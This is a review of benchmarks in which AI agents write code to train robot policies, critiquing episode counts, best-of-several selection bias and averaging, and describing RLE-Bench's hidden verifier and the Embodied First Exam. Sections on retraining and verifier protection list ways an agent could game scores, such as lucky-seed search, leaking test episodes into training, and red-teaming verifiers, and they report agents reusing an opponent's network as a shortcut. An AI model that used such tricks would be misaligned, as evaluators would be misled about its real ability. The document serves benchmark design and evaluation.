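The benchmark's references for these tasks use reinforcement learning without demonstrations, so the imitation-learning results are not directly comparable with them. The results still show that human-written code for the same simulator can do much better than the references. If the diffusion policy were the reference for peg insertion, the best agent's lead would fall from 94 points to 28, and Gemini, which scored 0.31, would be 35 points behind.

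A reference of 0.00 may come from a single unsuitable setting. Tao and colleagues note that PPO needs enough simulation steps per update on tasks such as peg insertion, and that they raise the discount factor (the weight on future rewards) when the default of 0.8 doesn't work. *On Policy RL Results*, published by ManiSkill's developers, gives training curves for tuned PPO on peg insertion, peg lifting, cube pulling and cube poking. Rerunning those settings would give the benchmark a better reference on the tasks that most affect its average.

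The references and the agents may also have faced different success tests. ManiSkill's *Setup* guide recommends running each evaluation episode to its full length and recording both whether the policy succeeded at any point and whether it was succeeding at the final step. These measures can differ a lot if training episodes end on success, because the policy gets no practice at what to do afterwards and may push a cube into the goal area and out the other side. Cube picking requires the arm to be still, so the choice of measure should matter less there. The reference success rates fit this pattern, at 0.92 for picking, 0.51 for pushing and 0.43 for pulling. This explanation is a guess, since the benchmark's protocol refers only to the simulator's completion criterion, but rerunning the reference code with both measures would settle it quickly.

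"Better than humans" can mean several things in this literature:

| Human baseline | What people contributed | What a lead over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped code (RoboCoach-Bench) | Code for general use, perhaps not tuned for the task | The agent can improve a starting point |
| Tuned public result (ManiSkill's PPO runs) | Settings chosen for each task | The agent can improve on published practice |
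| One expert-written part (Eureka) | The reward, with everything else held fixed | The agent writes that part better |
| Engineer with an equal budget | A solution made with the same information, compute and attempts | The agent does the job better than that engineer |

Lei and colleagues come closest to the last row in their physical-robot trials, which use a human-engineered configuration with a matched compute budget. In the simulated part of those trials, success rose from 0.53 to 0.64 over four tasks. That 11-point lead is about half the headline figure. The trials matched compute but not hours of human work.

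### Many scores seem to rest on fewer than 100 episodes

A success rate is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends on the number of episodes. If a policy succeeds in $s$ of $n$ independent episodes and $\hat p = s/n$, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate has the endpoints

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

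*LLMs as MDP Designers* uses the Wilson interval for its counts out of ten. This interval remains reliable for success rates near 0 and 1, where the simpler rule of adding and subtracting two standard errors does not. After 16 successes in 16 episodes, the simpler rule gives an uncertainty of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.81 to 1.00.

Many scores seem to rest on fewer than the stated 100 episodes. One sign of this, though not the only one, is that sixteenths appear in the agents' ManiSkill scores. A rate over 100 episodes can be any whole number of hundredths, but a rate over 16 episodes has to be a multiple of 0.0625, which rounds to 0.06, 0.12, 0.19 and so on. Only 15 of the 99 hundredths between 0 and 1 are possible with 16 episodes.

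The agents' ManiSkill scores include 29 values strictly between 0 and 1, if a score that the closed loop left unchanged counts once. All 29 are on the list, which could hardly happen by accident with 100 episodes. The same check gives different numbers for the other platforms:

| Agent scores from | Tasks | Step between scores | Likely episodes | 95% interval for a score of 0.50 | True rates compatible with a score of 1.00 |
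|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | 10 | 1/16 | 16 | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.81 and above |
| MetaWorld, one task at a time | 4 | 1/20 | 20 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.84 and above |
| MetaWorld MT10, Robomimic | 14 | 1/50 | 50 | 0.37 to 0.63 | 0.93 and above |
| RoboTwin | 4 | 1/100, in places 1/50 | 100, in places 50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.96 and above |

RoboTwin is the only platform where the scores clearly reflect the stated 100 episodes, and even there only some do. On two tasks (putting an object in a cabinet and placing a phone on a stand), all 14 closed-loop scores are even numbers of hundredths, while half of the one-shot scores are odd. If every score came from 100 episodes, the chance of all 14 being even would be about 1 in 16,000. The team may have tested the closed-loop policies on 50 episodes and the one-shot policies on 100.

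This check needs many scores, because a single 0.50 fits almost any number of episodes. It also can't rule out repeated episodes. If 100 episodes consisted of 50 starting positions, each run twice with a policy that always acts the same way, every score would be an even number of hundredths. Repetition could also explain the scores in twentieths, but not those in sixteenths, because 100 isn't a multiple of 16. Exact repeats add no information, so the intervals in the table would still apply.

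The figure of 16 evaluation episodes probably comes from a default setting. The PPO script in *RL Robotics Speedrun* (Tao, 2024), a small project by ManiSkill's lead author, evaluates on 16 parallel copies of the task for 50 steps, or 16 episodes. That is enough to follow training but too few for a benchmark score. The example in ManiSkill's guide runs 64 copies for 400 steps, which gives 512 episodes of a 50-step task.

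Four of the six distinct reference scores on ManiSkill's working-code tasks (0.51, 0.92, 0.43 and 0.73) are not multiples of 1/16, so the team must have evaluated the references differently from the agents there, perhaps over the full 100 episodes. This difference matters most where the scores are close. On cube picking, the best agents' 1.00 may not be a real improvement on the reference's 0.92, because a policy with a true success rate of 0.92 would succeed 16 times out of 16 in about 26% of tests.

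A Bayesian calculation gives a more direct answer. With a uniform prior, $s$ successes in $n$ episodes give the true rate a Beta$(s+1,\, n-s+1)$ distribution. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses this method to plot its robot results. If the agent's 1.00 means 16 of 16 and the reference's 0.92 means 92 of 100, there is a 23% chance that the agent's policy is worse. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to policy evaluation, gives a similar example from a pancake task. Policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and policy B in 11 of 17, which left an 11% chance that B was the better policy. The guide recommends always reporting the number of trials, since the same two percentages can support very different conclusions.

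Episode noise can't plausibly explain the larger leads. On the three MT10 tasks with working starting code, Gemini led the reference by 34, 42 and 38 points, apparently with 50 episodes each. These leads could still reflect a weak reference rather than a strong agent. They are also closer to one result than to three, because one policy learns all the MT10 tasks together.

### The highest of several noisy scores is too high

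Lei and colleagues compare one-shot and closed-loop scores on the 21 tasks with working starting code. Where both runs finished, the closed loop raised the score in 60.5% of cases, left it unchanged in 39.5% and never lowered it. They present this as evidence for the loop, but the pattern also suggests how they arrived at the scores.

A recount gives 69 improved pairs and 45 unchanged ones. Twenty of the unchanged pairs were already at 1.00, but the other 25 had lower scores, such as 0.88 or 0.62. If the closed loop had trained and tested a new policy in each of these cases, chance alone would have lowered many of the scores. The most likely explanation is that RoboCoach counts the one-shot result as its first attempt and reports the highest score among all attempts.

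This is a sensible way to develop a policy, but it biases the measurement. Suppose an agent makes $k$ attempts that all have the same true success rate $p$, and tests each on $n$ episodes. The average of the highest score is roughly

$$p + c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.16 for five attempts and 1.54 for ten. With a true rate of 0.40, this gives:

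| Episodes per attempt | Average best of 5 | Average best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

With ten attempts of 16 episodes each, an agent that improves nothing would appear to gain 19 points, or 7.5 points with 100 episodes each. Perfect scores are also easy to reach this way. A policy with a true success rate of 0.90 has an 87% chance of at least one perfect score in ten independent tests of 16 episodes.

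The formula describes the worst case. If one attempt is much better than the others, it will usually score highest anyway, and the bias will be small. Testing the winner again on fresh episodes and reporting only the new score removes the bias. Lei and colleagues describe no such test in their methods.

The smallest leads are the most likely to be due to chance. If every attempt on the seven imitation-learning tasks had been exactly as good as the reference, keeping the best score would still have produced an average lead of nearly 6 points, given five attempts per task, the number of rounds in the published log, and the likely episode counts above. Gemini's actual lead was 7 points. On most of these tasks, there is no good evidence that it improved on the human code.

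Placing a phone on a stand is an exception. All seven models beat the reference on that task, by 14 points on average, and Gemini beat it by 21. Selection among five attempts would explain about 7 points.

The same bias affects the comparison between one-shot and closed-loop results. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 14 points from the full loop on the four RoboTwin tasks, and best-of-five selection could account for about 6 of them. The bias matters less when comparing the full loop with versions that have one part removed, because each of those versions also keeps its best attempt. The finding that error messages and logs matter most is therefore more reliable than the estimate of the loop's total benefit.

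Selection can also happen inside a single training run. With its default settings, Tao's script tests the policy about 16 times during training, so anyone who reports the highest success rate is reporting the best of those results. The imitation-learning figures from Tao and colleagues quoted above, which are human baselines, are also the best success rates seen during training, so they are probably somewhat too high.

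### Each way of averaging answers a different question

Lei and colleagues' three averages each describe a different user:

- The mean over the seven models, 13 points above the reference, describes a user who picks one of these models at random.
- The best single model's mean, 20 points above the reference, describes a user who already knows which model is best.
- The mean of the best model on each task, 27 points above the reference, describes a user who runs all seven models on every task and keeps the winner.

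The last figure takes the best of seven runs, in addition to any selection within each run, and requires seven times as much compute. The paper reports it only in its supplementary tables and labels it clearly. The middle figure also involves some hindsight. Gemini leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.7 points, but episode noise alone gives each model's mean a standard error of about one point, so a second run of the benchmark could easily have a different winner.

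A few large leads also pull up the mean. Gemini's median lead across the 32 tasks is 9 points. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends the interquartile mean for comparisons with few runs, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Gemini's interquartile mean lead is 15 points. Its ordinary mean lead is 17 points if each of the three repeated ManiSkill tasks is counted once. Gemini is ahead by all of these measures, but the size of its lead varies by a factor of about two.

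Scoring a crashed run as zero suits a user who needs a working policy, but it combines two abilities: writing code that runs and writing code that trains a good policy. With crashes scored as zero, GPT-5.2 scored 0.41 in one shot and Gemini 0.40. Without the crashed runs, GPT-5.2 averages 0.45 and Gemini 0.61. Gemini's average rises more because it crashed on 11 tasks and GPT-5.2 on three.

Leaving out crashes isn't fair either, since the two models crash on different tasks and their remaining tasks may differ in difficulty. A benchmark should report the crash rate next to the average score with crashes counted as zero. The crash label is also unreliable. GPT-5.2's one-shot code for adjusting a bottle scored 0.00 with no crash label, while every other model scored at least 0.85. Its code probably broke something without raising an error.

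Pooling all episodes into one sample would be a mistake here. *Memory Without Curation* notes that the pooled success rate equals the average over tasks only if every task has the same number of episodes. If RoboTwin really has 100 episodes per task and ManiSkill 16, pooling would give each RoboTwin task about six times the weight of a ManiSkill task.

The seven models are also not seven independent tests of the loop. On poking a cube, five models scored exactly 0.62 in at least one of the two conditions, presumably ten successes out of 16. If five unrelated policies all had a true success rate of 0.625 and the first got ten successes, the chance that the other four would also get ten is about 1 in 600. The models may have submitted nearly identical code, and the benchmark may have trained the resulting policies with the same random seed and tested them from the same starting positions. If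 so, the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks.

### A sounder protocol

Carelessness like RoboCoach-Bench's is common in robotics. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of work on robot hands, mentions a large manipulation benchmark that uses one training seed and one evaluation seed per baseline, and quotes a warning that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. *Physical AI* cites an audit of LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, which found that many reported improvements were not statistically significant. Lei and colleagues published enough detail for others to find these problems, and many papers do not.

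Running more episodes would be the easiest improvement. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* says about 100 episodes are needed for an uncertainty of ten percentage points either way. That can take days on a physical robot, but a GPU simulator can run hundreds of episodes at once, so a benchmark could run 1,000 per policy and reduce the uncertainty to about three points.

A comparison of two policies should start both from the same positions. Episodes in which both succeed or both fail then don't show which is better, so the comparison depends on the number of episodes in which only the agent's policy succeeds ($b$) and the number in which only the reference does ($c$). If the policies were equally good, $b$ would behave like the number of heads in $b + c$ coin tosses. McNemar's test checks whether the observed $b$ is consistent with this. By the review's estimate, 57 matched pairs are enough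 to detect a 20-point difference at conventional statistical power. According to the review, the relevant sample size for claims about unseen objects is the number of objects, not the number of rollouts.

When episodes are expensive, evaluators can use methods that need fewer of them. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that checks results as they come in and stops once they are clear, which cut the number of trials by up to 32% without raising the error rate. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) provides a lower bound on a policy's success rate that holds at exactly the chosen confidence level and is as tight as possible. The bound suits claims such as "this policy succeeds at least 80% of the time".

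However, running more episodes only measures one policy more precisely. To measure the agent, a benchmark has to run it several times from scratch. *LLMs as MDP Designers* runs ten trials per task, each a separate round of writing code and training a policy. Its ARPG system succeeded in four of the ten trials on the lifting task, so a single trial would have been misleading whether it succeeded or failed.

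Suppose an agent's policies average 50% success, but their true rates vary from run to run with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 15 points. With $A$ agent runs and $E$ episodes per run, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{A} + \frac{p(1-p)}{AE}}$$

One run with 100 episodes gives a standard error of 16 points. Raising the number of episodes to 1,000 only reduces it to 15, while five runs with 20 episodes each, still 100 in total, reduce it to 8. The extra agent runs take the most compute because each includes its own training jobs, but no number of episodes can replace them. Training the final code with several random seeds would also show whether the agent found a better method or just got a lucky training run. The reference also needs to be trained with several seeds, since a single training run may have been unlucky.

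The episodes used to choose a policy should be separate from those used to report its success rate. The agent can compare its attempts on one set of starting positions as often as it likes. After the agent submits a final policy, the benchmark should test it once on starting positions the agent has never used and publish that score, even if it is lower than the earlier scores. A one-shot control with as many attempts as the closed loop should be given the same final test.

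None of these simulation studies compares the agent with human engineers working under matched conditions, which would be the most expensive item to add. Several engineers who know the simulator would get the same task document, starting code, GPU budget and selection episodes as the agent. The people running the benchmark would record the engineers' working hours and submit their final policies to the same test. One engineer would not be enough, because people's results also vary from one attempt to the next. A cheaper first step would be to give one engineer an afternoon with each of the weakest references, starting with the two that account for almost half of Gemini's lead.

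## Benchmarks that test the agent's work under hidden conditions

On RoboCoach-Bench, an agent's published score is probably the highest one it reached while it was still changing its code. RLE-Bench keeps development and scoring apart. The agent works in one environment and hands over a finished piece of work, and a verifier then tests that work in a second environment that the agent can't access. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RLE-BENCH*, introduce the benchmark and test 11 pairings of a language model and a harness on it. (Haitong Ma, the first author, isn't the Ma who led Eureka.)

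### The six parts of a task

Ma and colleagues define a task as

$$\tau = (I,\ E_{\text{dev}},\ B,\ \mathcal{A},\ E_{\text{eval}},\ M)$$

One of the policy-training tasks shows what the symbols stand for. It uses LIBERO-10, a set of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm.

| Part | Meaning | In the LIBERO-10 task |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | Instruction in plain text | Reach the highest success rate, with one given image encoder as the only pretrained component |
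| $E_{\text{dev}}$ | Development environment | Demonstrations, the encoder, and a service that runs the agent's policy and returns a score |
| $B$ | Budget | Four hours, one H100 GPU, up to 20,000 development episodes |
| $\mathcal{A}$ | Contract for the submission | One Python file of at most 1 MiB that can train a policy and run it |
| $E_{\text{eval}}$ | Evaluation environment | 500 episodes under the verifier's control |
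| $M$ | Verifier | Runs the file's training code, then the episodes, and computes the success rate |

When development ends, the submission moves to a separate container, which holds the random seeds, the exact state of the simulated world and any reference material. The agent never has access to this container and can't search the web while it works.

How much is hidden depends on the task. The hidden part may be the kitchen, the random seeds, the physics, or a whole task that the agent has never practised. Very little is hidden in the LIBERO-10 example, because the agent can practise the same ten tasks during development.

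### Nine families and one index

The 51 tasks fall into nine families, which belong to four workflows. The last column gives the scores of GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested.

| Workflow | Family | Tasks | What the agent hands over | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive control | Kitchen tasks | 15 | Control code, for use in new kitchens | 80.5 |
| Interactive control | Tools for other agents | 15 | Code and a manual, which five fresh agents use on an unseen task | 86.2 |
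| Interactive control | Tabletop physical reasoning | 5 | A finished scene or an answer | 80.3 |
| Policy learning | Humanoid motion tracking | 5 | A trained network | 78.9 |
| Policy learning | nanoVLA | 4 | A training file | 63.9 |
| Perception and estimation | Locating a pushed block | 4 | An estimator | 71.3 |
| Perception and estimation | Emptying a bin of metal brackets | 1 | A controller | 92.6 |
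| Mechanical design | Mobile base for three arms | 1 | A design and a controller | 61.3 |
| Mechanical design | Gravity compensation for hand-guided arms | 1 | Designs and control code | 54.4 |

(The kitchen family also varies how much ready-made robotics software the agent gets.)

The headline figure, the RLE Index, averages the families within each workflow and then the four workflows. For GPT-6 Astra this gives

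$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{80.5+86.2+80.3}{3}+\frac{78.9+63.9}{2}+\frac{71.3+92.6}{2}+\frac{61.3+54.4}{2}\right)=73.4$$

Individual tasks have very uneven weights. Emptying the bin, a single task, makes up an eighth of the index, the same share as 22 kitchen tasks combined. A plain average over all 51 tasks would put GPT-6 Astra at 79.3. The points also measure different things. In nanoVLA they are percentages of successful episodes, in the kitchen family they include a bonus for using fewer practice steps, and in mechanical design they combine several engineering criteria. The index can rank systems, but an index of 73.4 doesn't mean an agent completes 73% of a robotics engineer's work.

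The mobile-base task shows how a hidden test can catch unstable designs. The instructions list every required property, including stability, but not how the verifier checks it. All 11 systems earned at least 80% of the credit for a structurally valid design but none of the credit for static stability, which depends on the worst of the three arms. The zeros could also mean that the threshold is too strict.

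### nanoVLA: four hours to write a 30-minute training run

nanoVLA is the only family in which the agent trains a manipulation policy. Its name refers to nanoGPT, a small project for quick experiments in training language models. It has four tracks:

| Track | Test episodes | Pretrained parts | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, open design | 500 | DINOv2-base, an image encoder | LIBERO's official starting states |
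| LIBERO, robustness | 500 | Image and text encoders | Perturbations the agent never sees |
| RoboTwin, open design | 300 | DINOv2-base | New scenes without perturbations |
| RoboTwin, robustness | 225 | Image and text encoders | Perturbations the agent never sees |

At each call, the policy receives the instruction, two camera images of 128 by 128 pixels and the robot's state, and returns between 1 and 64 actions. The agent chooses everything between these inputs and outputs, including the network, how to process language, the optimiser, and whether to freeze or retrain the encoder. RLE-Bench supplies no policy, training code or simulator code, whereas agents in RoboCoach-Bench usually started from a working script.

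A full training run may take 30 minutes, so an agent with one GPU can fit at most eight consecutive runs into four hours, even if it does nothing else. The allowance of 20,000 episodes is less restrictive, since it would cover forty evaluations of 500 episodes. The agent therefore has to get much of its evidence from shorter runs and assume that a change that helps after five minutes of training still helps after thirty.

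Ma and colleagues' overview of the families lists a model checkpoint and validation loss for nanoVLA, but the detailed task description specifies a training file and the success rate. The results follow the detailed description. The difference matters because validation loss can rank policies in the wrong order, as Cowling's rollouts on a real arm showed.

### What retraining from scratch rules out

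The verifier runs the training in the agent's file once without internet access, stops it after 1,800 seconds (plus a two-minute allowance for infrastructure), and tests the resulting policy. It doesn't accept a trained network or use checkpoints from the development phase.

The simplest trick this prevents is training for too long. If the agent submitted a checkpoint, it could spend three and a half hours training a single network and present it as the product of a 30-minute method.

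Retraining also prevents an agent from submitting the weights of a pretrained robot policy, which would not fit in its file. One mebibyte of raw data holds about 260,000 parameters at 32 bits each, while DINOv2-base alone has about 86 million. An agent could still hide a tiny network in the file.

Test data could also leak into training. During development, the evaluation service sends observations to the agent's policy and gets actions back, so an agent could record successful episodes and add them to the demonstrations. A large collection of these recordings would not fit into the submitted file either.

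A more ordinary problem is an unrecorded manual step. For example, an engineer might lower the learning rate by hand when training becomes unstable, restart from an older checkpoint, and later be unable to reproduce the result. If a nanoVLA submission depends on such a step, the policy will be retrained without it. RoboCoach's published log included a fix for saved checkpoints that would not load, and a file submitted to nanoVLA with that fault would score zero.

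Luck is harder to remove. If an agent trains the same code five times and keeps the best network, retraining normally replaces that network with one from a new random run. But the instructions tell agents to fix the seed of every random operation. If this makes training fully repeatable, an agent can search for a lucky seed and write it into the file, and the verifier will reproduce the lucky network. This probably works only in part, because GPU arithmetic often varies slightly between runs. Testing on new episodes offers better protection. RoboTwin's held-out scenes provide that protection, but LIBERO's official starting states may not, because they are public.

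Luck can also hurt the agent's score. The verifier trains once, so a good method can score poorly because of one bad run. An agent that plans for 29 minutes of training also risks a zero if the verifier's machine is slightly slower.

Missing episodes count as failures, and a submission scores zero if more than about 5% are missing. A policy therefore can't raise its average by hanging in difficult scenes.

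Benchmarks of direct robot control can also restrict what an agent carries into the test. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which each model practises with a simulated humanoid for five episodes per task, then keeps only its notes and code for ten new scenes. These scenes have different rooms, lighting and task details, but ten are enough for only a rough score.

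nanoVLA's episode counts are much better. For a success rate of 50%, the 95% interval is about four points either way with 500 episodes and between six and seven with 225. Averaged over the four tracks, episode noise gives a standard error of at most 1.4 points.

### Development scores held up until the conditions changed

Ma and colleagues logged the agents' calls to the evaluation service and replayed their progress. In 29 of 36 sessions, the submitted version beat the first version the agent evaluated, and most of the improvement came early. The first version is easy to beat because it is often little more than a check that the code works. Eleven systems on four tracks would make 44 sessions, so the count leaves out eight. If those went badly, the true share of sessions that improved is lower.

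Systems that requested more development episodes tended to score higher, but the extra episodes may not have caused the higher scores. A capable agent may get a working policy sooner and so have more time to test it.

The comparison between development scores and final scores is more informative:

| Tracks | Final score compared with the last development score |
|---|---|
| Open design | Within 5 points |
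| Robustness, LIBERO | 19 points lower |
| Robustness, RoboTwin | 41 points lower |

A difference of 5 points is small, since two tests of the same policy with 500 episodes each can easily differ by that much. So the agents' own measurements on the open-design tracks were about right. This is mildly good news for benchmarks such as RoboCoach-Bench that publish scores from familiar conditions. An agent that can measure its policy on hundreds of episodes doesn't necessarily overestimate it, although scores from 16 episodes, with only the best attempt kept, are less reliable.

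The same measurements were badly misleading on the robustness tracks. The agents knew there would be perturbations but not which ones. Several tried to simulate them by disturbing the training data in ways they thought likely, but none closed the gap between their measurements and the results under the hidden perturbations.

Part of the 41-point drop comes from the test itself, since almost every policy gets worse when conditions change, and four hours is not much time to prepare for unknown changes. A human engineer might lose as much under the same rules, but nobody has measured this. The drop does show that a development score, no matter how many episodes it is based on, is a poor guide to performance in conditions that the development environment doesn't contain.

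### Tracking a human motion with a humanoid

In the other policy-learning family, the agent trains a controller for a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot has to reproduce 20 seconds of recorded human movement without falling. The five recordings are a dance, a fight, a fall followed by getting up, a run and a sprint. The agent gets a training environment it can modify and reference code for PPO, and has four hours on one GPU.

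The hidden part is physical. Training runs in a GPU version of the simulator MuJoCo with steps of 5 milliseconds, and the verifier tests the policy in the CPU version with steps of 2 milliseconds. It also varies the robot's dynamics, sensor readings, terrain and response delay, and gives the robot pushes. For each of eight hidden seeds the score is

$$s = 0.7\,T + 0.3\,U - 0.15\min(J/J_{\max},\,1) - 0.05\,F$$

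where $T$ measures how well the body follows the recording, $U$ is the fraction of the clip that the robot survives, $J$ is the jerkiness of its actions and $F$ is 1 if it falls.

GPT-6 Astra's policies tracked the recording with an average joint error of 33 millimetres and survived 99% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1's were less accurate, with an error of 40 millimetres, but survived 100% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra's did worst, with an error of 89 millimetres and a survival rate of 27%.

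Here the agent submits the trained network, which is scored without retraining, so a lucky training run counts in full. Ma and colleagues have calibrated the scoring thresholds only for the dance and describe those for the other four motions as provisional.

### Models lie closer together when they train policies

The table gives family or workflow scores for all 11 systems, with the average language-model fee per run over all 51 tasks.

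| Model | Interactive control | Motion tracking | nanoVLA | RLE Index | Fee per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3 | 78.9 | 63.9 | 73.4 | $76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.1 | 77.6 | 65.4 | 64.0 | $44 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8 | 76.8 | 63.0 | 53.4 | $62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.6 | 64.0 | 52.2 | 48.7 | $30 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.7 | 68.0 | 53.5 | 38.9 | $0.77 |
| Grok 4.6 | 25.3 | 27.5 | 51.0 | 29.0 | not reported |
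| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 17.0 | 28.9 | 55.5 | 26.8 | not reported |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.2 | 58.0 | 48.4 | 26.5 | $2.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.9 | 33.6 | 57.1 | 24.3 | $40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.3 | 24.1 | 16.4 | 20.3 | $0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.6 | 13.2 | 28.8 | 16.3 | $5.05 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the gap between models is much smaller in policy learning than elsewhere, and suggest that this work resembles ordinary machine-learning engineering. The family scores support the smaller gap mainly for nanoVLA, where nine of the 11 systems score between 48 and 65. The same nine range from 8 to 82 in interactive control. Their scores in motion tracking are also widely spread, from 28 to 79.

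Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 in interactive control, where the agent has to interpret camera images and act on them, but 57 in nanoVLA, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Apparently, an agent can write decent code for training a robot even if it can hardly operate one.

The narrow band could have less flattering explanations, though the data can't separate them. Thirty minutes of training limits every method, and methods that differ a lot after a day may look alike after half an hour. Recipes for LIBERO have been public for years, so the weaker models may be recalling much the same design. Half of the family's score also comes from the robustness tracks, where no system closed the gap.

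The top two scores in the nanoVLA column are too close to rank. Claude Fable 5.1 leads Claude Opus 5 by 2.4 points, but episode noise alone gives that difference a standard error of up to 1.9 points, and any variation between runs of the agent would increase it.

The fees for GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash differ by a factor of about a hundred, while their nanoVLA scores are ten points apart. The fees are averages over all kinds of task, so they don't show what a nanoVLA run costs, and they exclude GPU time. The table's $76 for GPT-6 Astra is its total bill of $3,899 divided by 51 runs. Ma and colleagues report a lower mean, $39, because they weight the four workflows equally.

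### What RLE-Bench leaves open

Each score in RLE-Bench comes from one selected run per system and task, so differences of a few points between systems may be noise. The scores are also too high if the selected run was the best of several.

The results compare agents only with one another. No engineer attempted the tasks with the same four hours and GPU, so a nanoVLA score of 64 could be well above or well below what a competent engineer would get. RoboCoach-Bench's platform references are flawed baselines, but they give readers something other than agents to compare its scores with.

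The benchmark runs entirely in simulation, which Ma and colleagues say does not establish reliability or safety on real robots. They also warn that publishing the benchmark may put its tasks into the training data of future models. Even if the verifier keeps its seeds secret, a model trained on a published solution would learn which network and training schedule work within 30 minutes. Avoiding that would require new tasks, not just new seeds.

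### The Embodied First Exam: tuning in one simulator, testing in another

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, cover far more ground, with 1,156 tasks in 35 suites and 47 simulated robots. The agent can control the robot directly, write a program that controls it, or train a policy. Most tasks come in more than one setting:

- Privileged: the agent has the full state of the simulator and can reset it as often as it likes.
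- Standard: the agent has only the robot's sensors, and by default it gets no resets.
- Realtime: like Standard, but the simulation keeps running while the model thinks.

RoboEngineer is a suite of 30 tasks involving drones, a racing car, humanoids and four-legged robots. It puts the agent in the position of an engineer who develops in simulation for a machine that behaves differently. The agent first tunes a controller in a simulator it can inspect, then deploys the controller to a second simulator that it can't inspect and whose dynamics differ in undisclosed ways. It reads the results, refines the controller and deploys again. Finally, it selects one version, which the verifier scores on new episodes. Some of the physics comes from real machines. For example, the drone tasks use a learned model of the air cushion near the ground and a wind model fitted to flight logs.

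This is a milder test than nanoVLA's robustness tracks, where the agent gets no feedback from the changed conditions. It is also closer to practice, because an engineer with a real drone can fly it, look at the log and try again. Most of RoboEngineer involves tuning controllers rather than training networks, but two of its tests provide a GPU and ask for a trained walking policy.

RoboEngineer is hard for current agents. The three strongest (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) together succeeded in fewer than 60% of their attempts at it, as they did in all but one of the other sizeable Standard suites. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the exam's 456 core tasks in the Standard setting.

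GPT-6 Astra did much better with full access, in the Privileged setting, than in the Standard setting, solving 77% of the 391 core tasks shared by both. To find out why, Wang and colleagues added features of the Privileged setting to the Standard one.

| What GPT-6 Astra had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Standard setting | 28% |
| Standard, without being told when it succeeded | 31% |
| Standard, with the exact state of every object | 45% |
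| Standard, with unlimited resets and saved states | 53% |
| Standard, with both object state and resets | 68% |
| Privileged setting | 77% |

Being able to retry helped the agent more than knowing the exact position of every object. With unlimited resets, only 14% of successes came in the first episode, and 66% came in an episode that began from a saved state, which let the agent repeat a difficult step without redoing the earlier ones. An agent that develops a policy in a simulator can also return to a saved state, but an agent working with a physical robot can't do so after the robot knocks over a jar.

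The exam protects its verifiers more carefully than most benchmarks do. Each task must fail when the robot does nothing and pass with the reference solution, where one exists. Before adding a suite to the exam, the team also instructs an agent to pass the tasks without solving them. If the agent succeeds even once, the team doesn't add the suite until the verifier is fixed. In the Privileged setting, the agent usually submits a list of actions, which the verifier replays in a fresh simulator, so moving an object to its goal in the agent's own copy of the simulator doesn't help.

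Even so, agents found a shortcut in a soccer match between teams of two humanoids. In the Privileged setting, all five winning attempts reused the opponent's walking network, which came with the simulator. In the Standard and Realtime settings, agents had to produce a gait of their own, and a comparison of two versions of the match suggests when training is worth the effort:

| Version | Attempts | Trained a policy by reinforcement learning | Scored a goal | Won |
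|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a GPU and a training library | 20 | 17 | 9 | 4 |
| CPUs only | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

All four wins came from trained policies. GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 with a trained gait and hand-written tactics, and lost 3–13 with a hand-written, tuned gait. The GPU version also came with training copies of the match and an example of how to train a walking policy, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the GPU, the copies and the example. The comparison covers one match against one opponent, and includes some models several times.

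Scores also depended on the harness. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the core tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 22% in Claude Code, where an adapter translated between the two companies' formats. The other two leading models changed by one to five points between harnesses. RLE-Bench tests each model in a single harness, so it ranks combinations of model and harness, and the harness may account for part of a ten-point gap between two models. Wang and colleagues made one attempt per test, so their results don't show how much scores vary between runs either.

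Agents rarely chose to train a policy outside the soccer match. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent classify 1,489 attempts sampled at random from the whole exam, and it found six that trained a policy. Few tasks supplied a GPU for training, and the time limits ran from 30 minutes to four hours, so writing a program or steering the robot directly was usually more practical.

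## Agents that write the controller instead of training one

Instead of training a policy, an agent can write the control program (code-as-policy) or steer the robot directly. Skill at training policies matters less on tasks where these methods work just as well, so a benchmark of agents that train policies needs both methods as baselines.

### A controller in a dozen lines

For the cube task from section one, a code-as-policy program might look like this, with distances in metres:

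```
repeat up to 3 times:
    image, depth = read_camera()
    pixels = find_object(image, "red cube")
    x, y, z = average(to_3d_points(pixels, depth))
    open_gripper()
    move_gripper(x, y, z + 0.10)
    move_gripper(x, y, z)
    close_gripper()
    move_gripper(x, y, z + 0.10)
    if gripper_opening() > 0.01:
        move_gripper(goal)
        stop
```

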